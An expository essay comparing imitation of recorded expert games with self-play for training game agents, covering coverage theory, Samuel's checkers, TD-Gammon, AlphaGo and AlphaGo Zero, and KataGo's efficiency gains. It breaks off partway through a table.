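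*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) separates the effect of copying errors from the effect of missing positions. If the experts are at an equilibrium and their games visit every position, a perfect copy of their moves has a Nash gap of zero. If some positions are missing, this guarantee fails, as in the game that Tang and colleagues constructed. When every position appears with probability at least β, the paper's bound for cloning grows in proportion to 1/β, so the guarantee is little better when a position appears once in a million games than when it is missing.

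Dominant strategies remove the problem because they give the opponent no reason to enter unusual positions. If R in the example instead gave the first player −1 after one reply and −½ after the other two, L would be best whatever the second player did, and a clone that guesses after R would be safe. For *n* players whose equilibrium strategies are all dominant, Bergerault and colleagues prove that the Nash gap is at most 2*n*ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the average difference between the clone's move probabilities and the expert's in positions the expert visits. With two players, a game length of about 40 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 6.4 out of a possible 80. With ε = 0.01 it is 64, which is nearly worthless. Most competitive games lack dominant strategies, because a dubious move that sets a trap is often the best choice against someone who will fall into it.

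### Learning from similar positions

Most of these results treat each position as unrelated to the others. A network can do better if it responds to an unfamiliar position as it would to a similar one in the records. In *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) measure coverage by features, the numbers that describe a position and a move to the learner. If an opponent steers the game to a position that never occurred in the records, its features may still fall within the range that the records cover.

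Features can also be too coarse. If every position has the same description, coverage is perfect, but the agent can't tell good moves from bad. Useful features keep only the differences that affect the result.

In the 3×3 race, Viano and colleagues trained clones with three kinds of features. When each combination of position and move had its own entry, the clone fitted the records perfectly but stayed exploitable. The same happened with hand-designed features based on similarities between positions. With a small linear neural network, exploitability fell to zero as the data grew. So the same records can be enough for one clone and too few for another, and a clone's score on the training games doesn't show which.

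Neural networks did not generalize this well in larger games. Viano and colleagues cloned a perfect solver for tic-tac-toe, and the clone remained exploitable. They also cloned a perfect solver for Connect4, in which the first player can force a win. A second Connect4 clone learned from the solver's moves against an opponent that sought out unfamiliar positions. The table gives the share of games that each clone won as the first player.

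| Opponent | Clone of solver's games | Clone of solver's answers to exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to beat the clone | 0% | 21% |
| Solver, noise level 1 | 0% | 32% |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 5% | 60% |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 21% | 81% |
| Solver, noise level 4 | 40% | 92% |
| Solver, noise level 5 | 54% | 97% |

A perfect first player would win every game, so even the weakest of these opponents exposed large gaps in the ordinary clone's play. Bad examples didn't cause these gaps, because the expert was perfect. Exploration helped a great deal but didn't eliminate the gaps. In 79% of games, an opponent trained to beat the better clone still kept it from winning.

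### Moves that nobody tried

An agent that learns a value function from recorded games faces another version of the coverage problem, because in each position it has to estimate the value of moves that no recorded player made. Some of these estimates will be too high by chance, and since the agent plays the move with the highest estimate, it tends to choose overestimated moves.

Suppose the agent knows that the recorded move is worth 0.5 points. There are also 20 untried moves, each worth 0.3, but the agent's estimates of them have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.15. The highest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.58. In roughly 85% of such positions, at least one untried move will look better than the recorded one, and the agent will lose 0.2 points by playing it. Real networks make similar errors on similar moves, which reduces the effect but doesn't reverse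 it.

Self-play would expose such an error, but more recorded games by players who avoid the move don't.

The usual remedy is to be pessimistic about moves with few examples. Cui and Du's basic algorithm subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√*n* from the estimate for a move that appears *n* times in a position. A move with 100 examples gets a tenth of the penalty of a move with one, and an untried move gets the lowest value the game allows. The algorithm makes separate estimates for the two players, so that each is pessimistic about its own prospects.

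If the records contain only L, a pessimistic first player values R at −1 and plays L. Pessimism doesn't help the second player choose a reply to R, because all three replies are untried and get the same pessimistic value, so the agent still has to guess. A pessimistic agent avoids moving into positions missing from the records, but its opponent can still move the game into one.

Pessimism also makes the agent pass over good moves that the recorded players missed. Counting examples doesn't work in chess, where most positions after the opening occur only once, so the agent needs some other measure of how unsure it is. Chen and Zhang say such measures are complicated to build and need a lot of tuning. Their alternative scores each player by its expected payoff, minus a penalty for straying from a known reference policy, which could be a clone of the recorded players. Coverage then depends on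 the reference policy, so a developer can check the coverage.

The method finds an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. Weakening the penalty brings the result closer to an equilibrium of the original game, but it makes a constant in the error bound grow exponentially. The proofs cover only games in which each player moves once.

Engine labels solve part of the problem more directly. In Ruoss and colleagues' dataset, Stockfish scored every legal move in each position, including the moves nobody played. The dataset still lacks most of the positions that follow from those unplayed moves.

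### What self-play covers

Self-play games must meet the same standard, but they change as the agent learns. In the L and R game, a beginner playing both sides tries both moves and chooses its replies at random. R earns 1/3 on average and L earns 0, so the agent starts to prefer R. The position after R then comes up often, and the agent learns the winning reply. Once it plays that reply more than half the time, R does worse than L and the agent goes back to L, having learned the refutation from the games in which it mistakenly played R.

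From then on, R almost disappears from the training games. In a real game, L would lead to many further positions, and training would keep adjusting the network to play them well. Because the same parameters determine the reply to R, these adjustments can also change that reply. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. If the probability of the winning reply drops below ½, R works again, but the agent will discover this only if it still tries R now and then. In some games, the agent may repeatedly forget and relearn the same answers.

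In *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) found that self-play covered too narrow a range of positions when they tried to prove who wins certain openings in 7×7 Killall-Go, a variant of Go in which White wins by keeping at least some stones alive. To prove a win for White, a solver needs an answer to every Black move, however poor, which is one half of unilateral coverage. Networks trained like AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for Go, chess and shogi, mostly see strong play by both sides and some nearby alternatives, so their evaluations can be badly wrong in positions that follow poor moves.

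Wu and colleagues therefore kept training the network while the solver worked, starting many of the self-play games from positions the solver had just reached. They also added positions it had already solved. Over 16 openings, the solver took on average 24% of the computing time it needed with a fixed network. Some forgetting was harmless here, and perhaps even useful, because the network only had to be accurate in the part of the game the solver was working on. Forgetting can weaken an agent that plays whole games against unknown opponents, because it has to be accurate throughout the game.

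Starting games from chosen positions works if someone knows which positions to choose. Otherwise, developers can randomize the agent's play. The agent can draw some of its moves from its policy's probabilities instead of always playing the best one, or add noise to those probabilities before it searches. Noise alone may only lead the agent to consider a move during its search, and the positions after that move enter the training games only if the agent plays it.

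If the agent plays R in 1% of games, a batch of 25,000 games, the size AlphaGo Zero used, contains about 250 examples. That is plenty for a refutation one move deep. But if the weakness appears only after three particular moves, each of which the agent makes 1% of the time, the sequence occurs about once in a million games, or once in 40 batches, whereas an opponent who has found it can play it every game. Even when the sequence does occur in training, the result reveals the weakness only if the agent continues well enough afterwards.

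More randomness makes such sequences more common but lowers the quality of the games. If each move has a 1% chance of being random, a player who makes 40 moves in a game will make at least one random move in about a third of games. At 5%, the figure is 87%. The value function then learns what positions are worth when both sides sometimes play at random, which can differ from their worth under good play.

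Developers can also keep a pool of past versions as opponents. If some of them still play R, the current agent keeps practising the reply, which protects it against forgetting. If a tenth of the games are against old versions and one in 50 of those versions plays R, a batch of 25,000 games includes about 50 examples of R. But if no earlier version ever found a particular plan, the pool gives the agent no practice against it, however many versions the developers keep.

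Systematic exploration has guarantees in small games. The method that Freihaut and colleagues tested on the grid tries to reach every position at every stage of the game, and its guarantee requires a number of expert answers that grows with the cube of the number of positions. The grid has 72 positions, so that factor alone is about 373,000. Viano and colleagues replace the number of positions with the number of features, but they have to assume that a linear formula in those features describes the game exactly. Regret minimization, the standard approach to poker, also has guarantees only if it keeps returning to every decision that matters. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a neural network playing full-size Go. An opponent trained to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, found a weakness that KataGo's self-play had not removed.

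## Checkers and backgammon: the first direct comparisons

In the 1950s and 1960s Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that learned both from its own games and from games between masters. He found advantages and problems in each source that came up again in later work, but he never compared the two sources under equal conditions.

Samuel's checkers program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached by adding up weighted terms, such as the difference in pieces and control of the centre, so learning meant finding good weights. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel had two copies of the program play each other. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights during the game to bring its score for a position closer to the score it got by looking ahead. The other, Beta, kept its weights fixed during each game and copied Alpha's if Alpha won.

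Alpha won 16 of its first 28 games and lost 12, and its weights fluctuated erratically. One reason was that when a bad move by the opponent suddenly improved Alpha's position, the program adjusted its weights as if it had scored the earlier position too low. Samuel reduced these adjustments and made other changes, and learning became much steadier. The program developed a good middle game but kept playing weak openings. After 28 games it still couldn't win a standard ending with two kings against one.

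Eight years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel used about 250,000 positions from master games. In each position, the program compared the master's move with the other legal moves. For each term, it counted how many alternatives scored lower than the master's move (*L*) and how many scored higher (*H*), and set the weight to (*L* − *H*)/(*L* + *H*). A term that always favoured the master's move got a weight of 1, and a term unrelated to the master's choices got 0.

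Learning from recorded games was far faster than learning from play. The program could process 300 to 600 recorded moves a minute, but only about one a minute in actual games, because it had to search deeply before each move. However, the method assumed that the master's move was the only correct one, which Samuel knew to be false in many positions. With weights from about 150,000 recorded moves, the program lost four games by mail to the world champion, W. F. Hellman, and drew one hurried game over the board. Samuel had also improved the search by then, so these results don't show how much the master games contributed.

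### Learning from the next position

Backgammon gave researchers a cleaner test, because a program can play it well without looking far ahead. Two players roll dice and race 15 checkers each around the board in opposite directions. A player can hit a lone opposing checker and send it back to the start, or block the opponent's path with groups of two or more. Winning before the opponent has taken any checkers off the board counts double and is called a gammon.

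Temporal-difference learning is a family of methods that shift the estimate for one position towards the estimate for the next. Suppose White leaves a lone checker one space in front of a Black one, and the program estimates White's chance of winning at 60%. Black hits with the 11 of 36 possible rolls that contain a 1. The program's estimate for White is 45% after a hit and 66% after a miss.

1. Black rolls a 1 and hits, so the estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.45, an error of −0.15.
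2. With a step size of 0.1, the program lowers its estimate for the original position by 0.015, to 0.585.
3. It also corrects the positions before that one, by amounts that shrink with a factor λ. If λ is 0.7, the previous estimate falls by 0.0105 and the one before it by about 0.007.
4. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the next estimate.

When Black misses, the same rule raises the original estimate by 0.006. The average of 45% and 66%, weighted by how often each happens, is 59.6%. Over many games, the corrections therefore nearly cancel and the estimate settles close to 60%. This arithmetic is exact only for a table with a separate entry for each position, because in a neural network each correction also changes the estimates for similar positions.

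In self-play, the program uses its estimates to choose the moves for both sides.

### The 1992 test

Gerald Tesauro of IBM had already built a strong backgammon program called Neurogammon, which won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Its network learned from expert games to score the expert's move above the other legal moves. This is close to behavior cloning, since training did not use the results of the games.

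In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) trained two sets of backgammon networks with the same design. Their inputs gave only the number of checkers at each location and whose turn it was. One set learned from more than 15,000 positions labeled with an expert's preferred moves. The other started with random weights and learned from self-play by temporal differences.

Self-play looked unpromising because random moves on both sides could make a game last hundreds or even thousands of turns, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play, and the untrained networks won about 1% of games against Gammontool, a typical commercial program. After 200,000 games and two weeks of computing, the best self-play network won 66.2% of games against Gammontool, compared with 59.4% for the best expert-trained network. In a 10,000-game match between the two, the self-play network won 55%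 of games, a margin far too large to be explained by luck with the dice.

Tesauro's self-play network was better at winning than the expert-trained networks, but it agreed with expert moves less often on a separate set of 500 test positions. AlphaGo Zero's network showed the same pattern many years later.

Tesauro suggested an explanation that fits the theory of distribution shift. The expert-trained networks copied a patient blocking style, which often led to complicated positions that they couldn't evaluate. The self-play networks tended to run and attack, which was less like expert play but led to positions they had trained on. He didn't test this explanation, for example by measuring the errors each network made in the positions it reached.

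Self-play may also have won because it supplied more data. At 50 moves a game, 200,000 games contain about 10 million positions, more than 600 times as many as the expert set. In an earlier experiment on the last stage of the game, when both sides are taking checkers off, expert-trained networks stopped improving as Tesauro made them larger, because they had begun to fit the peculiarities of about 1,700 training positions. Self-play networks kept improving and eventually caught up. The training targets in the full-game test also differed, since the expert-trained networks learned which move an expert preferred and the self-play networks learned who won. The test therefore shows that self-play worked better than the expert data Tesauro had, but it doesn't show that a network learns more from a self-play position than from an expert one.

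The comparison also covers only part of the game. Once the two sides had passed each other and could no longer hit or block, Tesauro let Gammontool finish the game for both players. The expert-trained networks had no training in these races, and the self-play network played them rather badly.

### Hand-made features and look-ahead

Neurogammon's inputs included hand-made features, which are numbers that describe things experts care about, such as the strength of a blockade. The networks in the 1992 test lacked this advantage, but the best self-play network still won 50% of 10,000 games against Neurogammon.

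In Tesauro's conference version of *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, he gave Neurogammon's features to a self-play network as well. This makes it possible to compare the effects of data and features, using each program's share of wins against Gammontool:

| Inputs | Expert data | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 59.4% | 66.2% |
| Board and hand-made features | 65% | 73% |

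Switching from expert data to self-play gained 7 or 8 percentage points, and adding features gained 6 or 7, so the two mattered about equally. These figures are rough because the programs differed in other ways. The self-play network with features had twice as many hidden units as the one without and trained for more than 300,000 games instead of 200,000, which probably accounts for some of its gain. Matthews (2006), in *Using Temporal Difference Learning to Train Players of Nondeterministic Board Games*, also found that networks could become stronger with both kinds of input, in experiments on backgammon and three other games of chance.

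The network with features became the basis of TD-Gammon. Only the earlier networks, which played at a strong intermediate level, taught themselves backgammon from nothing, although people often say the same of TD-Gammon. The versions that challenged the world's best players had human knowledge in their inputs, and the later ones also used lookahead search.

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reports three sets of games against leading players:

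| Version | Games | Net result in points | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Version 2.0 had much more training than version 1.0, but it also searched two moves deep, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from self-play. The samples are also small. In one match against the former world champion Bill Robertie, the program won 13 of 31 games, or 42%. The standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the result is consistent with a program as good as Robertie or one that would win only a quarter of its games against him.

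TD-Gammon's effect on expert play is better evidence that self-play can find things that human games don't contain. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls, such as 2-1, by advancing a checker to a useful point where the opponent could hit it. TD-Gammon instead separated its two rearmost checkers. Analysts used rollouts to compare the two moves, with a program playing on from each position thousands of times with different dice, and TD-Gammon's move did better. A few players tried it in tournaments and did well, and by 1995 the old move had almost disappeared from top competition.

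A clone trained on games from those 30 years would have learned the old move, and more games of the same kind would have reinforced that choice. The rollout wasn't fully independent evidence, since TD-Gammon played out the games, but the tournament results agreed with it.

### What the dice do

Self-play had worked less well in games without dice. Researchers had seen checkers and Go programs settle into a narrow range of positions and play a poor strategy, which looked fine because each program's only opponent had the same weaknesses. Tesauro gives several reasons why this didn't happen in backgammon.

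Backgammon has 21 different dice rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each on average, so even a player that always picks the move it rates highest will soon reach new positions. The dice don't make it try moves it rates poorly, but bad rolls regularly push it into positions it would have avoided, and it learns something about those positions.

Dice also help games to end. Backgammon pieces move only forward unless an opponent hits them, so even two random players eventually finish and the learner gets a result. In a game without dice, two untrained players might repeat the same moves forever unless the rules stopped them.

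The dice also make the value function smoother. Black can hit a lone White checker one space away with 11 of the 36 possible rolls, and a checker two spaces away with 12 if the space between is open. The risk is nearly the same, so a network that gives the two positions the same value won't be far wrong. In chess, every position is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play, and moving a pawn one square can turn a win into a loss.

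Smoothness also helped TD-Gammon choose between moves. Its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while the best move was often better than the next by much less. It still chose well because the positions it compared were so similar that their errors were nearly the same and cancelled out. Tesauro gives the example of two moves that win 84.6% and 84.0% of the time. A network that estimates them at 84.2% and 84.3% picks the wrong move despite being very accurate, while one that estimates them at 71.9% and 62.1% picks the right move despite much larger errors.

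### How much was the game itself?

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, asked whether TD-Gammon's success came from temporal-difference learning or from playing backgammon against itself. They kept self-play but replaced the learning method with about the simplest one available, known as hill-climbing:

1. Start with a network whose 3,980 weights are all zero, and call it the champion.
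2. Make a challenger by adding a little random noise to the champion's weights.
3. Play a few games between them in pairs, using the same dice with the sides reversed.
4. If the challenger wins nearly all of them, move the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. Then go back to step 2.

The method doesn't estimate either player's chance of winning or identify mistakes. Even so, over 100,000 rounds the champion went from winning almost no games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences, to winning about 40%. Pollack and Blair's best network won about 45%.

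Other networks trained against fixed opponents taken from three stages of the original run. Progress against the weakest opponent was fast at first and then slowed, because the learner was already winning most games. Progress against the strongest was very slow at first, because the learner almost always lost. A version in which the champion was its own opponent did better than all three. Self-play kept the chance of winning close to 50%, where a small improvement is most likely to change the result.

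Backgammon suits self-play training because a player who is behind usually still has a chance to win. In games between copies of the trained network, each side's chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85% while the two sides could still hit each other. A beginner who makes an early mistake can still win or lose through later moves, and so can learn from them. In many other games, an early blunder settles the result, and a beginner learns very little from the remaining moves.

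Pollack and Blair said that their networks had reached about the same level as Tesauro's 1992 networks. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, tested this by playing his old networks against Pubeval. The one with as many hidden units as theirs won 55.7% of its games, and his largest won 60.2%. Their networks had won 40–45% against Pubeval. He estimated that the difference between 55.7% and 40–45% was worth 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in tournaments, about the gap between an average player and a world-class one.

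When Tesauro repeated the hill-climbing experiment, his best score was 41%. The network's weights were still so small that it was in effect adding up simple terms, as Samuel's program had. His working hypothesis for the gap, which seems plausible, was that hill-climbing couldn't learn how the value of one feature depends on others.

Pollack and Blair were wrong about the level their networks had reached, but they did show that self-play can make a very crude learner much stronger at backgammon. Their networks also lost to Pubeval, which had learned from human preferences and used only simple sums. Self-play alone was therefore not enough to beat a program trained on expert moves, even in a game well suited to self-play.

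### Playing, or watching an expert

Tesauro's two sets of networks had learned from different kinds of information, and in 1995 he suggested trying temporal-difference learning on games against experts and on recorded expert games. He also pointed to HOYLE, a game-learning program that had done well by mixing short sessions against experts with longer sessions of self-play.

In a thesis, Matthews trained backgammon networks by self-play, against a player that moved at random, and against Pubeval. Matthews concluded that self-play can supply effective training data, but the network chose some of the moves in all three cases.

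Wiering and colleagues found that watching games was the slowest way to learn in their backgammon experiments. This fits their argument that a program that only watches never plays the moves it overrates, so it doesn't see them fail.

Learning only from expert games may be less of a handicap in backgammon than in other games because of the dice. Suppose the learner leaves lone checkers exposed too often. The expert avoids this when possible, but some rolls leave no alternative, and then the opponent sometimes hits the exposed checker. After enough games, the learner has seen many such hits, and its network can generalize from them to positions where the player could have avoided exposing a checker. Chess has no dice to force an expert into such positions, so a learner trained only on recorded chess games might do worse.

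Watching also looks better when the two methods are compared by computing time. With about 20 legal moves per roll, a learner that plays itself evaluates about 20 positions for every move, while a watcher evaluates only the one the expert reached. If these evaluations take up most of the time, watching 10,000 games takes about as long as playing 500 games of self-play. Watching could therefore be the better choice when computing time is limited, even if the learner gains less from each game, as long as the expert's games already exist.

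## Go: networks trained on human games against networks trained on self-play

Go has no dice, and Tesauro thought self-play had worked in backgammon mostly because of the dice. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other, and a typical position has around 250 legal moves. Early Go programs that learned from self-play by temporal differences, such as NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later published two much stronger programs. AlphaGo (2016) learned from human games and then from self-play, and its successor AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned from self-play alone.

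### A clone improved by self-play

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained AlphaGo in three stages:

1. A policy network learned to predict human moves from 29.4 million positions, which came from 160,000 games on the online server KGS. It predicted 57.0% of the moves in positions held back from training. The previous best was 44.4%.
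2. A copy of this clone played against earlier versions of itself, picked at random from a pool. Its moves became more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. After 1.28 million games, it won more than 80% of its games against the original clone.
3. A value network learned to predict who would win if the improved policy played both sides.

Cloning human play took about three weeks on 50 GPUs, and the self-play in the second stage took one day on the same number. After self-play, the network was at least 240 Elo points stronger than the cloned network when neither used search.

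During games, AlphaGo used search, with the policy network helping to select moves to examine. It evaluated positions by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a quick game that a much simpler policy played to the end. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

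Although self-play had made the policy a better player, the search worked better with the original clone. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because humans choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas the improved policy concentrates on a single move. A search needs several candidates to compare. However, AlphaGo played better when its value network had been trained on the improved policy's games than when it had been trained on the clone's.

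The finished program therefore took its candidate moves from human games and much of its judgment of positions from self-play. Both contributed a lot to its strength. On a single machine AlphaGo had a rating of 2890, which fell to 2077 without the cloned policy network and to 2416 without the value network. These drops don't measure the two sources exactly, because a simpler method replaced each network. A policy based on small patterns of stones replaced the policy network, and rollouts alone replaced the value network. The cloned policy network playing without any search was rated 1517.

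### One result per game

DeepMind had first trained the value network on every position in the human games from KGS. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones, because it had memorized the results of particular games instead of learning to evaluate new positions.

The KGS dataset contained 29.4 million positions but only 160,000 game results. An average game contributed about 184 positions, each differing from the last by one stone and all sharing one result. The network therefore had about 184 chances to learn to recognize each game, with only one result to learn from. Behavior cloning has much less of this problem because every position comes with its own move.

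Silver and colleagues solved the overfitting problem by generating 30 million self-play games and taking a single position from each. In every game, the clone played up to a random point, the program made one move completely at random, and the improved policy finished the game for both sides. The network trained on the position after the random move, together with the final result. Its error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the gap between training and test error had almost closed. The test error isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 0.37, because self-play positions may be easier or harder to predict than human ones.

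Taking one position from each human game would also have removed the repetition, but it would have left only 160,000 examples, and self-play supplied nearly 190 times as many. The random move also improved coverage a little by adding positions that neither the clone nor the improved policy would have reached.

Complete human games can evidently train a decent value function without self-play, if the training method allows for how few results they contain. A year later, DeepMind trained a newer network on KGS games to predict moves and results together, and gave errors in the result only a hundredth of the normal weight. Those errors were 0.177 on the training games and 0.185 on new KGS games. Because the network was trained mainly to predict moves, it had less opportunity to memorize who had won.

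### Search as the teacher

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and only the rules of Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used one network to produce both the move probabilities and the value, and dropped the rollouts. AlphaGo Zero's self-play loop could work only if the search produced better moves than the network alone.

Each simulation in the search starts at the current position and follows one line of play. At every step it takes the move with the highest score,

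*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move, *P* is the network's probability for the move, *n* is how many simulations have already chosen it, *N* is the total for all moves in that position, and *c* is a constant. On reaching a new position, the simulation asks the network for an evaluation and updates the averages along the line it followed. At first the search mostly follows the network's preferences. As the visits add up, the second term shrinks and the evaluations count for more.

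Suppose a position has two reasonable moves, A and B, and the network gives A a probability of 95% and B 5%. The positions that follow A are worth 0.50 on average, and those that follow B are worth 0.56. With *c* = 1, only about 10 of the first 100 simulations visit B, because A's higher probability still outweighs B's higher value. After 1,600 simulations, B has about 990 visits, or 62% of the total, and A has about 610.

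The network then trains to reproduce these proportions. Its loss for a position is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *q*(*a*) log *p*(*a*),

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here *z* is the game's result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), *v* is the network's prediction of it, *q*(*a*) is the share of visits that the search gave to move *a*, and *p*(*a*) is the network's probability for that move. In the example, training pushes B from 5% towards 62%, so the next search of a similar position starts with a better idea of where to look.

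If *q* is 1 for the move *a* that a human played and 0 for every other move, the second term becomes −log *p*(*a*), the ordinary loss for behavior cloning. AlphaGo Zero's policy is therefore also trained by imitation, but it imitates a search that improves as the policy does.

The search that AlphaGo Zero's network learned from also remained much stronger than the network alone. At the end of DeepMind's longest run, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds a move, but 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move without searching. The searches that produced the training games took only about 0.4 seconds, so the gap during training was probably smaller.

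The search can also reinforce the network's mistakes. If the network badly undervalues the positions after move B, and the simulations don't go deep enough to reveal this, B gets few visits and training makes it even less probable. To keep considering such moves, AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%. For the first 30 moves of a game, it also chose each move at random, with probability proportional to its visits.

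A new version of the network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one before it could generate training games. Training used only the most recent 500,000 games, so poor early games soon dropped out.

### The test against human games

In the first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over about three days, with 1,600 simulations for each move. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture on the KGS games. They used the same form of loss, but trained the network to predict the human move instead of the search's visit counts and gave less weight to game results. Both networks then played using search, with 0.4 seconds per move.

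AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves, was weaker than the human-trained player at first. It overtook that player within 24 hours of training and ended up much stronger.

The human-trained network predicted 60.4% of the moves in new KGS games and 54.3% of those in professional games, while AlphaGo Zero's network, which was trained without human games, predicted 49.0% of professional moves. But the human-trained network was worse at predicting who would win the professional games, with an error of 0.207 against 0.177 for AlphaGo Zero's network. The paper's main text states the opposite, but its table of errors is clear.

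This is much stronger evidence for self-play than Tesauro's test, since the architecture, the loss and the search used in play were the same or nearly the same. But it doesn't isolate the effect of where the positions came from. If AlphaGo Zero generated games at a steady rate, it had played about 1.6 million by the end of the first day, ten times the number in the KGS collection that DeepMind had used for AlphaGo. Each of its positions also came with the search's probabilities for every move, not just one recorded move. And the KGS games were played by amateurs, so the result is little evidence of how strong a network trained to imitate the best professionals would have been.

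DeepMind could have separated the effect of the positions from that of the labels by keeping the human positions and letting the search choose the moves to imitate, much as Ruoss and colleagues later did with Stockfish in chess. The paper doesn't include such a test. I suspect better labels account for much of the gain, but these results don't show whether they do.

Networks trained on self-play and on human games also learned different things, in a different order. AlphaGo Zero found several corner sequences that professionals commonly play. After 10 hours of training it favoured a weak corner move, after 47 hours it most often played a standard human sequence, and later it came to prefer a previously unknown variation. A network trained to imitate human games would have had the standard sequence from the start, but nothing in its training would have led it to move on from that sequence.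 AlphaGo Zero was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, chains of forced captures that can run across the whole board, which human beginners learn in their first lessons.

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero also won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The older program had learned from self-play too, and its networks had an older design, so the score does not prove that self-play is better than human data, though people often cite it as proof. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of the design separately by training four networks on the same stored games from AlphaGo Zero. Switching to a residual network, which is easier to train when it has many layers, gained more than 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value in a single network gained about another 600. Gains that large could produce a very lopsided match even if both programs had learned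 from the same source of games.

### AlphaGo Master

AlphaGo Master is a better test of whether starting with human games helps. It used the same learning algorithm, network architecture and type of search as AlphaGo Zero, but it was first trained on human games. In January 2017 it won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero, after a second, longer training run, beat Master 89–11.

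The ratings below come from DeepMind's tournament at five seconds a move. "Fan" and "Lee" are the versions of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui and Lee Sedol.

| Version | Human games | Network design | Handcrafted inputs and rollouts | Hardware in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Old | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Old | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | New | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
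| AlphaGo Zero | No | New | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Master was rated 1,119 points above Lee, although DeepMind was still starting from human games. Zero was rated another 327 points higher. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new network and the new way of learning from search, and a program that starts from human games could benefit from both.

In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the program's advantage over earlier versions to its freedom from the limits of human knowledge. They may be right, because a policy first trained to imitate human players gives low probabilities to moves that humans dismiss. The search then visits those moves less often, so the training games offer fewer chances to discover that they are good. If this effect persisted through millions of games, human data would do lasting harm.

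But the 89–11 match can't show that it did, because the two programs differed in other ways:

- Master used the handcrafted inputs of AlphaGo Lee, which describe such things as how close a group of stones is to capture. AlphaGo Zero's inputs showed only the stones, the recent moves and whose turn it was.
- Master still mixed rollouts into its evaluations. These had helped in 2016, but with a much better value network they may have added mostly noise and taken up computing time.
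- AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games, with a network twice as deep as in its first run. DeepMind published no corresponding figures for Master, which may simply have trained less.

The handcrafted inputs probably didn't weaken Master, since similar inputs later made self-play more efficient in another program, KataGo. The other differences are harder to judge. A controlled experiment would train two copies of AlphaGo Zero for the same time, with the same inputs and search, and start only one of them from human games. Without such an experiment, the match shows that human games were unnecessary for reaching this level, but not that they made Master weaker than it would otherwise have been.

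### What the games cost

AlphaGo Zero used the four TPUs in the table to play a match, but training took far more hardware. At 0.4 seconds a move and about 200 moves a game, one machine would need about 12 years to play the 4.9 million games of the first run. The 29 million games of the longer run would take more than 70 years at the same speed, and its larger network would have been slower. DeepMind finished in days or weeks only because many machines played at once.

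Nearly all the computation in self-play training goes into generating the games, which a developer with a stored collection of human games doesn't have to do. Silver and colleagues write that learning without human data takes just a few more hours than learning from it, which is true of elapsed time but leaves out this computation.

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40 in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Its main training run for Go took about 41 TPU-years. Facebook built an open-source version of the method, ELF OpenGo, which beat professional players after two weeks of training on 2,000 GPUs, or about 74 GPU-years, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). At this point only a handful of companies could train by self-play from scratch, while anyone could download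 the KGS games.

KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, became slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo's final network with about a fiftieth of the computation. Wu trained it from random play for 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the type that Facebook had used, or 1.4 GPU-years in all (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019). KataGo won between 60% and 64% of the games in each of three 400-game matches against that network.

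KataGo didn't get there by playing far fewer games than AlphaGo Zero, since it played 4.2 million. Its games were much cheaper. It began with a small network that cost about a twenty-fourth as much per evaluation as the final one, by Wu's rough measure, and moved to larger networks as the smaller ones fell behind. Its searches were shorter too, and several other changes let it learn more from each game. Wu estimated the value of six techniques by removing each in turn from runs of about two days:

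| Technique removed | Computation needed for the same strength |
|---|---|
| Predicting the score and who owns each point | 1.65 times |
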